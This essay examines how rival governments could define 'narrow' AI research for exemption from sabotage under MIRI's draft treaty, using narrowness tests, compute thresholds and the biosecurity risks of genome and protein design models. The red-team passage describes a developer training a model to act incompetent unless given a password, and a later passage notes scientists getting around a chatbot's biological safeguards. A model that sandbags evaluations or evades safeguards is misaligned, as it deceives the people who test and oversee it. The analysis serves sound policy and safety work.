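After MIRI published its draft, a sympathetic reader posted a list of possible tests for separating narrow research from the dangerous kind, calling them bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. One of the drafters replied that they had no good answers about the details of Article VIII and would probably spend a couple of months on the question. The tests are rough but worth considering, because several would produce evidence that two governments could examine together.

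Useful examples include a weather model like AIFS, a genome model like Evo 2, and a general-purpose language model that a company has trained further for drug discovery. A fourth is a system that discovers algorithms by writing many variants of a short program, running them and building on the fastest. Suppose that this fourth system handles only program code and that its developers never trained it on ordinary text.

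A declared-task test would require the developer to name a specific task in advance, and predicting text would be too broad. The weather model passes easily. Evo 2's task, predicting the next letter of DNA, sounds narrow but closely resembles predicting text, and training on it also gave the model some ability to solve puzzles with binary digits. The drug-discovery model passes if its task is proposing molecules that bind to a target, but fails if the declaration must also cover its original training. The algorithm system's developer would have to declare something like "sort short lists faster", because "improve programs" is not specific.

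The commenter also suggested making researchers explain why their work is promising, and accepting only reasons specific to their field. A weather team could cite decades of atmospheric records. But researchers could easily fake such reasons, as they can in grant applications.

An inspector could test whether a system is narrow by retraining a small copy of it without the data from its field, much as neuroscientists learn what part of a brain does by observing what fails after it is injured. If the copy still performed well in that field, its ability would seem to come from a more general source. A weather model would pass the test because it would have nothing to learn from if its weather records were scrambled.

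Nearly every trained system fails at a task without the relevant data. The algorithm system would stop working without its knowledge of programming, so it would also count as narrow, although it is probably the one a rival should worry about most. A better test would measure what a system can still do after the data is removed. The drug-discovery model could still write software and summarise a contract without chemistry, whereas the weather model could do nothing useful without its weather records.

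**Copying the system into another field.** Under this test, a system would not be narrow if other researchers could move it to a different field and it worked well there. The result depends on whether they move the trained model or the method. A trained weather model is useless for proteins, but the diffusion method works for both protein structures and crystals, so a rule against portable methods would exclude many of the systems that an exemption should protect. An exemption for finished models can avoid this problem by testing only the model, but Article VIII concerns research, so it has to deal with methods.

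Another suggestion was to forbid searches through "algorithmically rich spaces", or collections of possibilities that include many different procedures. This would cover the algorithm system, which the removal test missed. Read literally, it would also cover the training of any large neural network, which is a search through a vast number of possible procedures. Negotiators could limit the test to systems that search for computer programs. The two sides would then dispute whether it covers the drug-discovery model, because a language model can also write programs and somebody would have to find out whether the company used it that way.

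A red team, a group of specialists who try to make a system do something it shouldn't, could test each system with a list of forbidden tasks, such as writing a working training program or making a small language model learn faster. They could not put these requests to a weather model at all, and they would probably get nothing useful from Evo 2. The drug-discovery model could probably do some of the tasks, unless the extra training had destroyed its general skills. The algorithm system could search for a faster way to multiply matrices, the operation that accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a neural network.

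Red-teaming gives the most relevant evidence of the five, but the two sides would have to agree how far the team may modify the system, because with unlimited retraining any network can become a different model. Failure to find a dangerous ability also proves little if the developer is cheating, since a developer could train a model to act incompetent unless the request contained a password. The team also needs a working copy of the model. Anyone can download Evo 2, but a drug company may not want to give its best model to experts whom a foreign government trusts.

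### Where the verdicts differ

No agency has ruled on whether systems like these qualify for an exemption. The verdicts below come from applying the wording of each definition or test to what the four systems can do.

| Definition or test | Weather model | Genome model | Drug-discovery language model | Algorithm-discovery system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Article VIII) | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt | Depends on the algorithm sought |
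| Three properties (Aguirre) | Exempt | Exempt | Borderline: capable and general | Borderline: capable and autonomous |
| Range of tasks (European Commission) | Exempt | Probably exempt | Not exempt | Probably exempt |
| Superintelligence (Sanders–Casar bill) | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on the original model | Exempt |
| Precursor traits (Sanders–Casar bill) | Exempt | Doubtful because of weapons | Probably not exempt | Probably not exempt |
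| Declared task | Exempt | Unclear | Depends on whether the original training counts | Depends on the declaration |
| Removing knowledge of the field | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear | Exempt |
| Copying the trained model | Exempt | Probably exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Searching for algorithms | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear | Not exempt |
| Red-team trial for AI research | Exempt | Exempt | Probably not exempt | Not exempt |

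The weather model passes every test, so rivals could exempt weather forecasting without first agreeing on a theory of narrowness. The genome model passes nearly all of them. The more serious of the two doubts about it concerns weapons, a different danger from the one that motivates MAIM.

The drug-discovery model shows why purpose is a poor guide to whether a system is narrow. Drug discovery is on Article VIII's list of encouraged research, and the company may have no other interest. But its system is a general-purpose model with some extra training, and a thief or later owner could use it for other work. A rival that judged the system by its capabilities would classify it differently from one that judged it by the company's purpose.

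Opinions differ most over the algorithm system, because it is narrow in the ordinary sense. It does one kind of task, has no knowledge of the world and could not hold a conversation. But if that task is making AI cheaper to train, the system could still contribute to intelligence recursion, and a definition based on generality alone would exempt it. Any usable definition therefore has to exclude systems that improve AI, however specialised they are, and this exclusion has to cover what a system can do as well as what its owner has announced.

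### Two ways to be wrong

A definition of "narrow" can fail by exempting a dangerous project or by leaving a harmless one under threat. In the earlier inequality, the first error lowers *p* (the chance of sabotage after crossing the line) and the second raises *q* (the chance of sabotage after holding back), so both weaken deterrence.

A stricter definition usually excludes more dangerous projects but also more harmless ones. Suppose states register 1,000 scientific projects, ten of which are covers for dangerous work. A test catches nine of the ten but also wrongly fails 5% of the harmless projects, or about 50. One dangerous project gets through, and about 85% of the projects that fail are harmless. A rival that treated a failed test as proof of cheating would usually be wrong, even though the test is fairly accurate.

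Rivals would also disagree about how to make the trade. Let *r* be the chance that a particular project is dangerous, *D* the cost of sparing it if it is, and *H* the cost of threatening it if it is harmless. It makes sense to withhold the exemption when *rD* is greater than (1 − *r*)*H*, which means when

*r* > *H* / (*D* + *H*).

A rival that fears for its survival might set *D* at 99 and *H* at 1, and would refuse to exempt any project with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. The project's owner, who would suffer most of the harm from a wrongful threat, might consider the two errors equally bad and set the limit at 50%. If both agree that a project has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the owner would still exempt it and the rival would not.

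Better evidence alone would not make two governments apply a definition alike, because a phrase such as "does not advance general cognitive capabilities" requires judgement, and each side will judge with what it stands to lose in mind. If the definition instead specified a test, such as whether a model can write a working training program, the two sides would have to accept the same result even if they disagreed about what was at stake. They would bargain once, when they chose the test. However, cheats could learn from a published test exactly what to hide, so the negotiators would probably have to keep some of the questions secret or change them regularly.

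The rivals would also have to decide how to treat unclear cases. MIRI's drafters cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated all information about making atomic weapons as restricted until a commission decided otherwise. Their own article has the opposite default, leaving research free unless it falls into a restricted category. The stricter default is easier to defend for an exemption from MAIM than for a domestic law. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a system with a forbidden trait is illegal and its owner could go to prison, whereas a system outside an exemption only lacks a guarantee that it won't be targeted, and most such systems never would be. But a strict default would also leave the status of more harmless projects in doubt, which encourages governments to hide them.

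### When the answer arrives

Timing is the main weakness of a definition based on outcome. Nobody can show that a system outperforms people in most domains until it exists and somebody has tested it. The other half of the Sanders–Casar definition is worse in this respect, since the clearest proof that an AI can disempower humanity would be that it had done so. The definition would therefore treat any project as permissible until it had succeeded. A rival that waited for that evidence would act too late, because the owner could already have copied the finished model to other sites, and sabotaging the data centre where it was trained would achieve little.

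Testing for the bill's precursor traits gives an earlier answer, arguably too early for a criminal law. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors have said current models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models already in use. This objection matters less when deciding which scientific systems to exempt, because an exemption does not need to cover today's leading chatbots, and excluding them does no harm to weather or materials models.

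Inspectors can apply only some of the better tests before training begins. They can read the declared task, look at the training data and see what type of output the model will produce. They cannot yet copy the finished model into another field or give it to a red team, so they could miss unexpected abilities like Evo 2's puzzle-solving. An exemption granted before training would therefore have to be provisional, and the rival would have to honour it during the weeks of training, when sabotage would do the most damage.

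## Would a limit on training compute separate science from frontier projects?

A laboratory can calculate how much computing a training run will take before it starts, so a compute limit could settle a project's status in advance, whereas red-teaming has to wait for a finished model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that inspectors can verify the total after training, and that a high limit leaves universities and small companies alone because the most advanced models cost many millions of dollars.

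Outsiders can also check a training run's compute to some extent. The total depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, so a foreign analyst who knows how many chips a building contains, and of what type, can calculate the most computing it could have done in a month.

### The limits MIRI proposes

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets the most detailed limits. A state would have to report in advance any training run above 10^22 operations and open its code and data to inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 operations unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology. People could keep using existing models, including larger ones, but could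 not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The draft caps this further training because developers have already released many of these models, and nobody can recall them.

Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would need about a week at full speed to reach the monitoring limit and two years to reach the prohibition. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run of 10^24 operations at around a million dollars. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, puts it in the high millions. A well-funded research institute could afford even the higher price.

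MIRI set the prohibition below the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China released that January, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train. MIRI did not think such models yet posed the danger that concerns it, but it wanted a margin for error.

### How to count

Developers usually estimate training compute with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is one unit of data, such as a fragment of a word, an amino acid or a letter of DNA. The six comes from two operations per parameter for each prediction (a multiplication and an addition), plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. *C3P* (2026), which describes a model of bacterial genes, applies the rule to biology.

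The largest version of Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and processed 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so its training took about

6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 operations.

Brixi and colleagues give the same figure. It is more than twice MIRI's prohibition and a little over half of DeepSeek-R1's total.

The rule is easy to misapply. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The correct estimate for V3's training uses the smaller number and comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using the larger number gives 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

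The protein model ESM3 shows the opposite mistake. It has 98 billion parameters, and its developer, EvolutionaryScale, advertised 771 billion "unique tokens" of training data. At the standard six operations per parameter per token, these figures give 4.5 × 10^23 operations, well below the prohibited level. But Biohub's *ESM3* puts the total at over 10^24, and Brixi and colleagues estimate 1.07 × 10^24. These totals are higher because training repeated much of the data, so the model processed about 1.8 trillion tokens. A developer who declared only the unique data would make a prohibited run appear permitted.

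Rivals would also have to agree on which computing counts. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and leave out earlier experiments and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic data. Counting synthetic data could matter for ESM3, whose training data included hundreds of millions of structures and functions that other software had predicted. C3P's developers did count computing of this kind, adding 8 × 10^18 operations to their total for running an existing protein model on 26 million proteins before training began.

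The rule works less well for weather and materials models, because they often use the same parameters many times for neighbouring places or atoms. Their training compute is easier to estimate from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. Google DeepMind trained the weather model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 of its TPU v4 chips, each with a top speed of 2.75 × 10^14 operations a second. Together the chips could have performed at most 2.1 × 10^22 operations in that time. Chips rarely run close to top speed during training, so the true total is probably around 10^22.

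The size of MatterGen's training data gives a rough idea of how much compute its training used. The model learned from about 608,000 materials, so its training would have reached the monitoring limit only if it had used 1.6 × 10^16 operations per material. Evo 2's training used that many operations on 68,000 letters of DNA, and a crystal with a small repeating unit seems unlikely to have needed as many.

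### Which models would need permission?

The table shows how MIRI's limits would apply to each model if its developer were about to train it. Most of the compute totals come from Brixi and colleagues or from applying the same rule. The row for specialised protein models, which include AlphaFold, relies on Epoch AI's estimate that the leading ones use about a tenth as much compute as the leading protein language models. The last two rows are language models, included for comparison.

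| Model | Learns from | Training compute (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | Needs a carve-out |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Needs a carve-out |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| Largest specialised protein models | Proteins | Roughly 10^23 | Monitored |
| Evo 2, middle version | DNA | 9.4 × 10^22 | Monitored |
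| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.3 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| GraphCast | Weather records | Around 10^22 | Close to the monitoring limit |
| Evo 2, smallest version | DNA | 6.6 × 10^21 | Below monitoring |
| MatterGen | Crystals | Probably below 10^22 | Probably below monitoring |
| Qwen3-14B | Text | 3 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
| StarCoder 2 | Mostly computer code | 3.9 × 10^23 | Monitored |

Only two of the scientific models would need an exemption, and most scientific work would probably not even need monitoring. Epoch AI has catalogued 1,196 recent AI models in biology, most of which have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A model with a billion parameters could train on about 1.7 trillion tokens before reaching the monitoring limit.

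That may change as the models grow. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the leading protein language models has recently grown 3.7-fold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. At 3.7-fold a year, a series of models that starts at the monitoring limit would reach the prohibition limit in about three and a half years.

The cap on further training would affect work on existing models unevenly. It would let a laboratory train the largest Evo 2 model on about 410 billion more letters of DNA. Evo 2's developers used 600 billion in the final stage of training, which lengthened the stretches of DNA the model could handle, so nobody could repeat that stage on the finished model. But fine-tuning it to design bacteriophages would fit easily within the cap. One pass through 5,000 genomes of about 5,400 letters each takes less than 10^19 operations, or one ten-thousandth of the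 cap.

### Similar totals, different abilities

No limit on training compute could reliably separate Evo 2, which works with strings of DNA letters, from Qwen3-14B, the language model that Breslow and colleagues compared with it. Qwen3-14B can write a program or summarise a scientific paper, but it took only about a third more compute to train than Evo 2.

StarCoder 2, a model that writes computer programs, is an even harder case for a limit. It took about a sixth as much computing as Evo 2, so MIRI's rules would allow a training run of its size with monitoring but prohibit one of Evo 2's size. StarCoder 2 is weak by current standards, but a rival worried about automated AI research has more reason to watch a programming model than a genome model. An exemption based only on compute would favour the programming model.

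Compute is also a poor guide to how good a biological model is. Epoch AI considers the supply and quality of data a tighter constraint on progress in the field than compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion. *C3P* reports that PromoGen2, with 149 million parameters, did about as well as a version of Evo 2 more than 40 times its size in a test of finding bacterial genes that are switched on together.

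This means that a laboratory kept below the limit could still do excellent work, so a low limit may hinder biology less than the table suggests. It also means that a small model could increase the risk of biological weapons.

### A stricter line for biology

That worry helped produce a stricter rule for biological models rather than an exemption. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American developers to report their most powerful models to the government. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

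The order expressed concern about models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain biological weapons, among other dangers. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that an existing model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, already exceeded the lower, biological threshold by a factor of six. Evo 2's training compute is 22 times the biological threshold but about 2% of the general one. The reporting rule would not have covered a language model the size of Qwen3-14B.

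MIRI's draft would cap training for both kinds of model at 10^24 operations but allow exceptions for work such as medical technology. It relaxes a general rule for science, whereas the executive order tightened one for biology. Both choices make sense given what the drafters feared. MIRI is mainly worried about a system with broad superhuman abilities, and a genome model is unlikely to lead to one. The executive order also had to cover what someone could do with knowledge of genomes alone.

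The two approaches are compatible, because requiring reports on a model is different from threatening to destroy it. A government could require reports on every biological model trained with more than 10^23 operations while a rival promised not to sabotage any of those models. If the rival could see the reports, it might find that promise easier to make.

### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

A limit on training compute controls ability only as long as developers need the same amount of compute to produce it, and they keep finding ways to use less. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute required for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year.

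At those rates, matching DeepSeek-R1 would have taken fewer than 10^24 operations by mid-2026, within 15 to 18 months of its release. MIRI's prohibition would therefore probably now allow a new model as capable as R1, which it was meant to exclude. Within four to five years, 10^22 operations would achieve what 10^24 achieve today, and developers could train such a model without any monitoring.

It could happen sooner. MIRI says more recent data suggest a trend much faster than threefold a year, though it gives no figure. At tenfold a year, for example, the gap between its two main limits would close in two years. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

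Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. Fine-tuning can add a good deal of ability for a small fraction of the original computing, and a model can produce better answers by doing more computing each time it is used. Brixi and colleagues demonstrated the second method when they used Evo 2 to design DNA that would be accessible to a cell's machinery in some places and closed in others. Evo 2 proposed many versions of a stretch of 128 letters, two other models predicted how accessible each version would be, and the software kept the best before moving to the next stretch.

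Evo 2's designs matched the target pattern more closely when it proposed more versions at each step, which added nothing to its training compute. With 30 or more versions per step, the designs scored around 0.9, where 0.5 would be chance. The researchers used the method to write short messages in Morse code, with narrow and wide accessible regions as dots and dashes. Arc Institute later reported that collaborators had put these designs into mouse stem cells, where the measured patterns matched the predictions with scores of 0.92 to 0.95.

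Developers can also use the results of a large training run to make a small model. Another group compressed Evo 2 into a compact model for studying how DNA folds inside the cell, which cut the time and memory needed for later work by a factor of 500. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count the original model's training compute toward the compressed model's total. If they did, a scientific tool that needs very little compute could require an exemption, but if they didn't, somebody could use the same technique to pass off a small model derived from a powerful language model as a minor project.

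### Why MIRI would keep one anyway

MIRI accepts most of these objections and says it would rather limit what a model can do. But developers can test a model's abilities only after training it, so MIRI settles for a limit on compute as a rough substitute that a government can enforce in advance.

Nobody knows how much computing would produce superintelligence, either. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's average error falls as training compute grows, but this doesn't translate neatly into what the model can do. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. MIRI sets its limit low because of this uncertainty, but admits that 10^24 operations is still a gamble.

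The drafters also point out that arms agreements often use numbers because words are easier to dispute. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left them less to argue about than a ban on "large" tests would have.

The strongest part of MIRI's case depends on the rest of its draft treaty. The treaty restricts research into better algorithms, which should make a compute limit go out of date more slowly, and it lets officials revise the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. MAIM restricts no research and has no such body, so a fixed limit used for an exemption would go out of date faster, and two hostile governments would have to renegotiate it themselves.

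Negotiators could regularly cut the monitoring limit to keep up with language models, but this would burden scientific projects. If they cut it threefold each year, a run the size of the smallest Evo 2 would need inspectors after one year, even though genome models had come no closer to doing AI research. Negotiators could instead lower the limit only for models trained on text or code, but they would then be sorting models mainly by training data, and compute would only determine how closely inspectors looked at each one.

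## What harm could biological design models do?

Sorting models by their training data would exempt protein and genome models, along with weather models. That is right as far as AI research is concerned. But a biological design model (one that learns from protein, DNA or RNA data and predicts or proposes biological molecules) might help somebody make a toxin or a more dangerous virus, even if it is useless for building superintelligence. Sabotage may be a poor response to that danger, but a government that promises to leave such models alone will still want to know how serious the danger is.

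### The official view in March 2025

The fullest official assessment is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A committee of scientists examined what AI tools add to a biologist's existing abilities and reached a different answer for each of three tasks.

The tools could already design toxins and redesign existing ones. Because toxins do not spread from person to person, the committee expected any harm to be local. Making an existing pathogen more virulent was harder. Some tools might model a few specific features related to virulence, but there was too little data, and virulence depends on networks of interactions that are difficult to model. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. The committee considered this the most important ability to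 monitor, because it would add most to the risk of an epidemic or pandemic.

The committee warned against restricting biological research unnecessarily and recommended an "if-then" strategy. Officials would list in advance the datasets and abilities that would change the risk, and start an assessment when one appeared. One example was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" (a new virus able to copy itself).

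### Viruses that infect bacteria

A candidate appeared six months later, in September 2025, when researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute released the bacteriophage work described earlier. In that work, 16 of 285 designs from the Evo genome models became working viruses. The final version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* by King, Driscoll and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in August 2026.

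The team used ΦX174, a well-studied virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, as a template. The models generated thousands of complete genomes, and the researchers chose which ones to make. One of the working viruses packages its DNA with a protein only distantly related to the one ΦX174 uses. A mixture of the new viruses also killed *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. A comparable mixture of natural viruses could not, according to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that indexes research.

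Whether this meets the National Academies' condition depends on the meaning of "predictably". Only about one design in 18 worked. Simon Jackson, who studies phage therapy at the University of Waikato, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of the working viruses had acquired mutations, so evolution had probably helped improve the designs. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that the viruses are also more than 90% similar to known ones. The committee's statement that no tool can design a virus from scratch may therefore still be strictly true, but it is much less reassuring than it was in March 2025. An if-then strategy that waited for perfect reliability would defeat its purpose.

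ΦX174 was also an easy place to start, because its genome is very short and longer genomes have more parts that must work together. As genomes get longer, CAS expects the number of designs that researchers must make and test to rise far faster than the cost of computing. *From prompts to genomes* notes that a model can write plausible-looking DNA that doesn't meet all the conditions for a working virus or cell.

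Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, wrote a commentary accompanying the paper. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* quotes their view that nobody should use this approach to design viruses that infect people, animals or plants. They also think governance has fallen behind the technology.

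### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

A researcher who has designed a protein on a computer often orders the matching DNA from a specialist supplier. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. The check can catch a dangerous protein only if its sequence resembles one in the database.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft scientists and their partners used freely available AI tools to redesign toxic proteins, then checked whether screening software recognised the results. They worked entirely by computer simulation. The software missed thousands of the redesigned versions. The team worked discreetly with suppliers and other specialists for ten months to produce an update, which they distributed worldwide.

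The update has improved screening but has not made it complete. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, reports that upgraded software can detect some AI-redesigned sequences and that developers will have to keep adapting it. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft chief scientific officer who led the project, also expects new weaknesses to appear, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

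Nobody made the redesigned toxins, so the study could not show that they would have worked. Scientists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), working with Horvitz and another member of the Microsoft team, investigated this using harmless proteins as stand-ins. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted structure and still lose its activity. The tools could not reliably produce proteins that both worked and escaped detection, and testing them took considerable time, skill and money.

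This is good evidence that the screening gap was less dangerous than it first looked, but it is getting old: in their revised abstract, Ikonomova and colleagues limit the conclusion to design tools in common use in early 2024. Tools have improved a good deal since then, as Biohub's laboratory results suggest, although designing a protein to bind to a target is a different task from redesigning one so that it keeps its activity.

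### Sorting the dangerous tools from the rest

Many biological models, such as AlphaGenome 2, have little to do with toxins or viruses. An exemption that excluded all biological models would lose much of its value, so negotiators would need some way to identify the dangerous ones.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made the best-known attempt to assess the risks of AI biological tools in September 2025. Their Global Risk Index covered 57 state-of-the-art tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", for high concern, and 15 as "Amber", which calls for further case-by-case assessment. The other 29, about half, received neither rating. Several of the Red tools had functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity.

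*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, says the index covers a tool's capabilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and how easily people can obtain it. None of these measures generality or training compute. A small, free model for one kind of virus could raise concern on all three and still easily pass the tests of narrowness discussed earlier.

The index does not name the finalist tools, as Manlangit and colleagues note, so it would be hard to use in an agreement between rivals. A science ministry could not use it to find out whether its own model was rated Red, and a foreign government would have to take the ratings on trust. Withholding the names may still be sensible if a published list would direct attackers to the most dangerous tools.

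It is also a snapshot of a field that changes every few months. RAND is building a continuously updated version, with public summaries and details for "trusted government audiences". In a contest between the United States and China, one of the two governments might not have access to those details.

### What still stands in an attacker's way

Sceptics can accept all these findings and still doubt that design models would give an attacker much of a weapon. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* points out that design software is harmless until somebody produces the protein. The National Academies committee found that AI design tools do not necessarily make production easier. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to test whether the product works.

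The gap between computing and laboratory work is probably the sceptics' best argument, and it has held up fairly well. Teran (2026) calls the gap a significant constraint in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) that draws on interviews with experts. Automation may reduce it. In one project, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments on a platform belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But the experts interviewed said that automated laboratories mostly repeat particular procedures and lack a human researcher's flexibility.

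The low success rate of AI designs is less reassuring. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, told the Science Media Centre that genome models pose less risk than ordinary language models, because researchers must test each genome in the laboratory and most fail. That would matter much more to an amateur who could make only a few designs than to an institute that can make 300 and needs only some of them to work. García Ojalvo hopes the success rate will improve but doubts it will rise sharply, because training data is limited.

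The other main obstacle is a shortage of data. Scientists have collected huge numbers of genetic sequences but far fewer good records of how differences between viruses affect the way they spread or cause disease. For this reason, the National Academies committee considered data the leading indicator of new abilities. Teran found that models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, especially in cases unlike their training data.

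The shortage of data is a strong argument for now, but it could weaken quickly because ordinary research on vaccines and outbreaks may fill the gap. It is also unclear how much data a model would need. Allison Berke, an engineer at RAND, told Scientific American that nobody knows whether a model must learn from a particular kind of virus to reproduce one like it, or could extrapolate from more general data. If models can extrapolate, keeping a few sensitive datasets private will offer less protection.

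### When a chatbot helps a novice

General-purpose models create a different danger because they can help people who lack expertise. A chatbot can explain a paper, help to plan an experiment and suggest why it failed, all in plain language, whereas a protein design tool is of little use to somebody who cannot prepare its input or understand its output. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the most immediate misuse risk from AI in biology is that it lowers the expertise people need.

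Studies of how much language models help non-experts with laboratory work have had mixed results. Teran considers these studies much more informative than written tests of biology, because a model can answer correctly without enabling its user to do the work. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each judged that their latest models could give meaningful help to people with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help with a novel catastrophic weapon. Both companies have since released stronger models.

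One advantage of general models is that a company can train them to refuse dangerous requests and can watch how customers use them. These safeguards are imperfect. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that in September Anthropic reported working scientists getting around its biological safeguards, though the company did not assert that they intended harm.

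The Frontier Model Forum argues that general models and biological tools are more dangerous together than either is alone. General models let people with less training use the tools, and increasingly operate the tools themselves. The tools could let an expert attempt something worse than was possible before.

Design tools and chatbots tend to add more risk together than separately, because helping with different steps of an attack multiplies its chance of success. Suppose an attack requires a workable design and somebody able to carry it out, and that each has a 10% chance. The attack then has a 1% chance of success. A design tool that triples the first chance raises the total to 3%, and so does a chatbot that triples the second. Both together raise it to 9%. These numbers are invented, and a real attack would involve more steps.

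The forum describes its concerns as preliminary, and its evidence is mostly expert opinion. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) takes a similar view, describing general models, design tools, automated laboratories and AI agents as a "capability stack". Microsoft belongs to the forum, so its agreement adds little independent support. The Belfer Center also attributes the risk to a combination, in its case of frontier models, biological data and manufacturing.

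If they are right, inspectors who test a biological model by itself could underestimate its danger. An unchanged tool that was harmless in a novice's hands one year might be dangerous the next because chatbots had improved. An exemption would therefore need regular review, even for models their developers no longer work on.

### Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data

Evo 2's developers left dangerous viruses out of its training data. An exemption could require developers to do the same, and inspectors could check the data before training began.

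Inglesby and Hanke praised this precaution but warned that someone could partly undo it by training the model further on pathogen data. In August 2026, they called it an open question how easy this would be and how far it would go, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*.

Two months later, a study led partly by the UK AI Security Institute tested the effect of removing viral proteins from the training data of one family of protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes with and without viral proteins. The models trained without them were meaningfully worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, particularly for viruses that infect humans, but did about as well as the others on non-viral proteins. The filtering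 also became more effective as the models grew from 8 million parameters to 3 billion.

However, further training restored the lost performance, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest models. These tests concerned predictions about proteins, so they do not show that a restored model could design a dangerous virus. Genome models might also behave differently. But for a model that anyone can download, leaving out data now looks like a modest obstacle at best.

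Excluding data from training is a more useful precaution if the developer keeps the model on its own computers, where outsiders cannot retrain it. It is also more useful if the excluded data is hard to obtain, since Maiwald and colleagues' result assumes access to it. A rule about training data therefore needs to be combined with some control over who can have the model or the data.

### Safeguards that could be conditions of an exemption

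Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and colleagues have proposed restricting data that could teach a model to make viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease, or evade immunity or treatment. Their system resembles the rules that confine work on pathogens such as Ebola to high-security laboratories. Two rival states could each apply such a system at home without exchanging the sensitive data, but each would have to trust that the other's laboratories were following it.

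Managed access would control the model instead. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes a framework in which a developer rates a tool's risk, gives different users different levels of access and checks that they are legitimate. *Risky Business* describes a method NTI has developed to screen what users enter into protein design tools.

Controls around the model matter more for biological design than for chatbots. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that the methods developers use to make general models behave well transfer poorly to biological ones. One likely reason is that a chatbot's user has to describe a task in words, so the model can refuse it based on the description. A protein model may receive only a sequence or structure, which could be the same for a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

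Managed access makes misuse harder, but it also makes it harder to reassure a rival state, which is another aim of an exemption. When a model is released openly, foreign experts can check that it cannot do AI research, and the rival's own scientists gain a stake in it. Restricting access is probably justified for Red tools, and foreign inspectors could still test the model at the developer's site. Openness seems the better choice for a model of human genes with no obvious connection to weapons.

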